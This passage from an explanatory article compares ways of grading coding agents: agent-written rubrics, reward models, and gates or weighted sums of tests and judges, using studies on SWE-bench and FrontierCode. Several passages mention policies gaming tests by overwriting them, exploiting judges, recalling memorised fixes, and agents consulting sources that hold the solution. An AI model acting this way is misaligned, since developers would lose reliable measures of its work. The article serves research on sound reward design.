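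METR's figure for the same kind of mistake is much lower. It showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found wrongly rejected patches for only one issue. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because with so few issues the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. A faulty test also doesn't reject every good patch, and most patches that fail a faulty test may be wrong anyway.

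Tests that are too specific can reward memorization instead of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. In training, such a test would reward a rollout that used memorized details of the original fix and give nothing to one that solved the problem as written.

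OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. Human reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass, while the AI agents that OpenAI used as investigators found this in 4.1%. An audit of tasks that a model keeps failing would miss most faults of this kind.

### An agent that writes the rubric

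In January 2026, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tested rubrics on SWE-bench Verified. Their method doesn't run the patch at all:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository for up to 30 turns. It can't see the hidden tests, the human fix or the project's later history.
2. It writes about 20 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3, on four axes. *File change* covers whether the edits are small and in the right place, and *spec alignment* covers whether the patch does what the issue asks. *Integrity* covers cheating and side effects, such as weakened tests. *Runtime* covers whether the code should behave correctly when it runs.
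3. GPT-5 reads the issue, the rubric and the finished patch, and marks each criterion as met or not met. The patch's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

The researchers had two small Qwen3 models write 16 patches for each issue, and used the scores to choose one. They compared this with other ways of choosing:

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
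|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Sonnet | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Sonnet | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by Sonnet | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The hidden tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric closed 63% and 56% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one, while the generated tests closed 38% and 36%. This is a good result for rubrics, but a model wrote those tests, which had to run without errors as well as separate good patches from bad ones. The result doesn't show that a rubric beats the project developers' tests, because those determined which patches counted as successful.

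The researchers also used ROC-AUC to measure how well the rubric scores agreed with the hidden tests on Qwen3-32B patches. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. The rubrics reached 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

That figure appears to pool patches from all the issues, so it may partly reflect lower rubric scores on harder issues. GRPO compares patches for the same issue, where the ranking could be less accurate.

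Rubrics worked better when Sonnet explored the repository before writing them. When it wrote the rubric from the issue alone, the share of resolved issues fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. For Qwen3-32B, that put the rubric slightly below GPT-5's plain estimate. Exploring the repository helped because Sonnet could then write criteria specific enough for a judge to check. One rubric written without the repository required that the patch "targets code paths handling relational operators", while the version written with it required a `visit_Compare` method in a named class.

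Sonnet may also have memorized some of the original fixes. OpenAI got a related model, Claude Opus 4.5, to recall a SWE-bench Verified fix, including one comment word for word. The comparison with tests and reference patches is still reasonably fair because Sonnet wrote those too, but rubrics for a private codebase might be worse.

### When the tests pass and the rubric objects

A rubric is most useful if it catches faults that the tests miss. Raghavendra and colleagues treated any score below 0.7 as a rejection and sampled 100 issues. GPT-5 then classified the rubric's judgments as useful or not, using the human fix and the hidden tests for reference.

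When the tests passed a patch but the rubric rejected it, 54% of the failed criteria were useful. The useful ones most often failed because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% weren't useful because they required one particular fix, repeated another criterion or contradicted the task. When the rubric and tests agreed, 78% of the judgments were useful.

No engineer checked these labels, and GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was partly reviewing its own verdicts. Even if the labels are correct, 54% is a weak basis for trusting a rubric score over a test result when the two disagree.

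In one example from the plotting library Matplotlib, the program crashes when a user adds a small inset plot to a figure and saves it with tight margins, because a drawing object called the renderer is missing. Qwen3-32B's patch returns a box of zero size whenever the renderer is missing. This stops the crash and the tests pass, but the layout code now ignores the inset when it trims the margins. The rubric catches this fault because it requires the inset to keep its correct position and size.

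The same rubric also requires the patch to set `self.figure` before a certain call. A programmer could instead get a renderer from the figure and pass it along, but this sound fix would lose points. A Django rubric goes further and limits the change to a method between lines 1218 and 1230 of one file.

The original human fixes averaged only 0.82 under Sonnet's rubrics, losing points especially on file change, and 0.67 under Qwen3-32B's. Some of these deductions may be fair, since METR's maintainers would have rejected a third of the human patches they saw. But when a human fix fails a criterion about exactly where to make an edit, the rubric is more likely to be wrong than the programmer.

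### Repeatability and cost

To test repeatability, GPT-5 graded 100 of Sonnet's criteria five times each. Its verdict changed at least once for 2 of them, compared with 9 for criteria written by Qwen3-32B, so better criteria also made the judge more consistent. The choice of judge mattered less. With Sonnet's rubrics, GPT-5-mini selected patches that resolved 52.6% of the issues, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 55.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

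Rubrics were also cheaper than generated tests, at least for 16 patches:

| Method | Writing it, per issue | Grading, per patch | Total for 16 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | $0.245 | $0.003 | $0.293 |
| Generated tests | $0.499 | $0.001 | $0.515 |
| Reference patch | $0.640 | $0.006 | $0.736 |

During training, a policy may attempt the same issue many times, which changes this calculation. Grading with tests costs about a third as much per patch, so at these prices the tests become cheaper overall after roughly 130 attempts. If the project already has good tests, they are cheaper from the start.

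These prices leave out the work of getting a project to run. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie et al., 2026) started with more than 1,000 GitHub repositories as sources of training tasks and kept 77, after discarding those that failed to build or had no runnable tests. An agent can write a rubric for a repository that nobody has managed to build, which may be the strongest practical argument for rubrics on software.

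### Partial credit for failed patches

If a policy resolves an issue on 10% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 43% chance of containing no success. Under GRPO, a pass-or-fail reward then provides no training signal, because every attempt in the group gets the same score. Rubric scores vary more. Patches that passed the hidden tests mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while failed patches had a wide range of scores, often around 0.4 to 0.5.

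Some of that partial credit is for doing no harm. The Matplotlib rubric has 22 criteria, and a patch that changed nothing would meet at least nine of them, such as adding no unnecessary imports and leaving the constructor alone. This hardly matters when the rubric is used to choose among finished patches, because another patch usually scores higher. In training, if every attempt in a group fails, a patch that does almost nothing could outrank one that changes the right function but contains a mistake, and the policy could learn to avoid risky edits.

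Policies can also game tests, for instance by overwriting them. The integrity criteria should catch that, but a program could prevent it more reliably by restoring the original tests before running them. Exploits that work on a judge are harder to block. Raghavendra and colleagues did not train a policy on their scores, and they list reward hacking as future work. Their patches all came from fixed models that had not been trained to score well on the rubric, so the 0.886 doesn't measure how well the rubric would hold up in training.

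### A good selector can be a bad reward

Experiments with another kind of grader are a clear reason not to assume that rubric scores would stay reliable. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that read an agent's complete attempt and estimate the probability that it resolved the issue. These models use no rubric and learn from attempts that researchers have labelled by running tests.

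Two early versions were almost equally good at choosing the best of several attempts, raising the share of resolved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as training rewards, the first produced steady improvement, but training with the second became unstable and eventually collapsed.

Choosing a patch depends only on which one comes top, but training uses every score. Suppose a grader scores four repairs of the shop's `find_orders`:

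| Repair | Tests | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 0.95 | +1.02 |
| B | Pass | 0.20 | −1.64 |
| C | Fail | 0.80 | +0.49 |
| D | Fail | 0.70 | +0.13 |

The grader is a perfect selector here because it picks A, but its scores, used as a reward, strongly discourage a correct repair and encourage two broken ones. Its ROC-AUC for this group is 0.5, no better than guessing.

Of the two reward models, the one that trained well had an AUC of 0.764 and the other had 0.669. They also differed in calibration, which is how closely scores match success rates. When a well-calibrated model scores attempts at 0.9, about 90% of them are correct. The average mismatch was 0.077 for the better model and 0.210 for the worse one.

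Shum and colleagues conclude that ranking and calibration both matter for training. The two models differed in both, so the experiment can't separate their effects. When the score is the whole reward, ranking probably matters more, because comparing attempts within a group removes any constant error. Calibration becomes more important when a developer adds the score to a test result, because the two must then be on compatible scales.

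A developer who wants to train on rubric scores should therefore check how well the scores rank all the attempts in a group, not just how often they put the best one first.

### Three ways to combine them

The simplest combination is a *gate*, in which the rubric score counts only if the tests pass. The other obvious choice is a *weighted sum*:

> reward = w × test result + (1 − w) × rubric score

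The test result is 1 or 0, and w is the weight of the tests in the sum. If w is more than one half, every repair that passes outranks every repair that fails, and the rubric only breaks ties between repairs with the same test result. If w is less than one half, a repair that fails the tests but has a good rubric score can outrank one that passes.

The table shows the advantages for four repairs. E is correct and tidy, F is correct but clumsy, G is well designed but has a bug, and H is bad.

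| Repair | Tests | Rubric | Tests alone | Gate | Sum, w = 0.3 | Tie-break, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Pass | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.63 | +1.41 | +1.21 |
| F | Pass | 0.3 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.09 | +0.73 |
| G | Fail | 0.8 | −1.00 | −0.82 | +0.09 | −0.73 |
| H | Fail | 0.2 | −1.00 | −0.82 | −1.41 | −1.21 |

The gate does not reward the clumsy repair, even though it works. The sum with w = 0.3 scores the broken repair slightly higher than the clumsy one. That ranking would be a mistake here, but right if G had failed only because a test required a particular function name. The tie-break seems the best default when the tests are sound.

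When every repair in a group fails, the rubric alone determines the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them to full strength however small the rubric's weight is. A developer worried about models gaming the rubric could skip those groups, but would lose the partial credit it gives to failed repairs.

### Evidence from training

Shum and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the finished version of SWE-RM. An attempt earned its score from the reward model, plus 1 if the tests passed and minus 0.5 if the agent never finished. Apart from that last penalty, this is equivalent to a sum with w at exactly one half. On SWE-bench Verified, the model resolved 54.8% of the issues, compared with 51.8% after training on tests alone. The order was the same on four other benchmarks:

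| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reward model | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poor reward model only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training with the good reward model alone worked about as well as training with the tests. It produced faster gains at first because of the reward model's more detailed scores, but smaller gains later, which the researchers attributed to errors in those scores. The poor reward model was about as good at selecting patches, but training with it roughly halved the results on most of these benchmarks.

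SWE-TRACE is closer to rubric training. An agent writes a rubric for each issue, covering which functions the policy should change, what kind of edit it should make, whether it works in a sensible order, and how many steps it takes. A trained reward model then scores the complete attempt against the rubric. Han and colleagues add that score to the test result as a tie-break, with w above one half, and train with GRPO:

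| Model | Reward | Issues resolved | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Tests only | 36.2% | 29,800 |
| 4 billion parameters | Tests and rubric | 38.9% | 26,800 |
| 30 billion parameters | Tests only | 61.1% | 30,600 |
| 30 billion parameters | Tests and rubric | 63.5% | 27,600 |

Both versions of each model started from the same checkpoint, so the comparison is a fair test of the reward. The roughly 10% reduction in tokens makes sense, because a pass-or-fail reward gives a short, direct repair the same score as a long, wandering one.

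A third approach keeps the rubric out of the reward. At ByteDance, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used it to choose an agent's steps while collecting examples for fine-tuning:

1. The agent proposes three or five possible next actions.
2. A judge scores them on four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. The agent carries out the best one.
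3. When the attempt ends, the tests run. The researchers keep the attempt only if it passes.
4. The model learns to imitate 500 of the successful attempts.

In another version, the judge compares stretches of five or seven steps, including the results of each action. The fine-tuned models resolved these shares of SWE-bench Verified:

| How the examples were collected | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
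| No fine-tuning | 28.0% |
| Tests only | 36.6% |
| Tests, best of 3 actions | 39.3% |
| Tests, best of 5 actions | 42.6% |
| Tests, best of 3 stretches of 7 steps | 40.2% |
| Tests, best of 3 stretches of 5 steps | 40.5% |

With the best of five actions, the share of attempts containing an avoidable error, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, also fell from 32.7% to 27.8%, and the average attempt went from 35.2 turns to 32.0.

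However, the judge also saw the human fix, so it could steer the agent towards the right file without relying on the rubric. The experiment had no run in which the judge had the fix but not the criteria. The results therefore show that an informed judge helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the rubric.

The same advantage may explain why a judge weaker than the agent still helped. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that resolved 48.0% of the issues, compared with 43% for the judge. Fine-tuning on examples chosen by tests alone gave a resolution rate of 46.8%, while using both tests and the judge to choose examples gave 50.6%.

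Each score in these three studies has a margin of error of about four points, because the benchmark has only 500 issues. Adding a second grader raised scores by between 2 and 6 points, so none of the gains is decisive alone. But all three studies found a gain, with different companies, models and methods, so the second grader probably helps.

All three studies measured success mainly with tests. They show that a rubric or reward model can help a policy pass more tests, but the main reason for adding a rubric is to improve aspects of the code that the tests miss. Nobody asked maintainers whether they would merge the new patches.

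There is less evidence from training for the gate. ThinkingBox multiplies its checks together and got good results, but few of its tasks involve a judge. ByteDance's method applied the rubric first and then used tests as a gate on the examples. A gate also makes the reward subject to every fault in the tests, since a correct patch that fails a badly written test gets no reward, however highly the judge scores it.

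### FrontierCode

The most careful use of a gate is in a benchmark. For FrontierCode, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had maintainers of 36 open-source projects decide what would stop them merging a change. These *blockers* can come from a test or from a judge, and only patches that clear them all earn a weighted rubric score. The benchmark uses a different check for each kind of quality:

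| Quality | Check |
|---|---|
| The change works | Tests run on the patched code |
| It builds and breaks nothing | The project's own commands run without errors |
| The agent's new tests are meaningful | They fail on the original, broken code |
| The change stays within scope | A program checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with help from a model |
| The code suits the project | A judge reads the diff |

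For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and wording in the patch. This deals with the `get_annotation` problem but brings back a source of error that ordinary tests don't have. The model may also edit the application code, which could repair a bug the test should have caught.

In one task, the agent has to create a helper for printing warnings in a C++ program and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the helper and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the helper, so an ordinary test would pass. The maintainer's blocker criterion still rejects the patch, because if somebody later changes where the helper sends its messages, only the first line of the warning will go to the new destination.

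Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading mistakes than in SWE-Bench Pro. The figure comes from their own analysis of agents' attempts, and they describe it in one place as fewer wrong acceptances and in another as fewer wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so it needs outside confirmation. A large improvement is still believable, because task writers had to try to get lazy solutions past their own rubrics and then check whether a valid alternative would pass.

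In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 tasks in FrontierCode's main set. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the agents' internet access then became a problem, so version 1.1 gives zero to any run that consulted a source containing the solution.

The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At 40 hours each, the 60,000 training tasks in SWE-TRACE would take 2.4 million hours, or about 1,200 years of full-time work. Sonnet's rubrics cost 25 cents each, so most training tasks will probably use rubrics like those, despite their unnecessary requirements.
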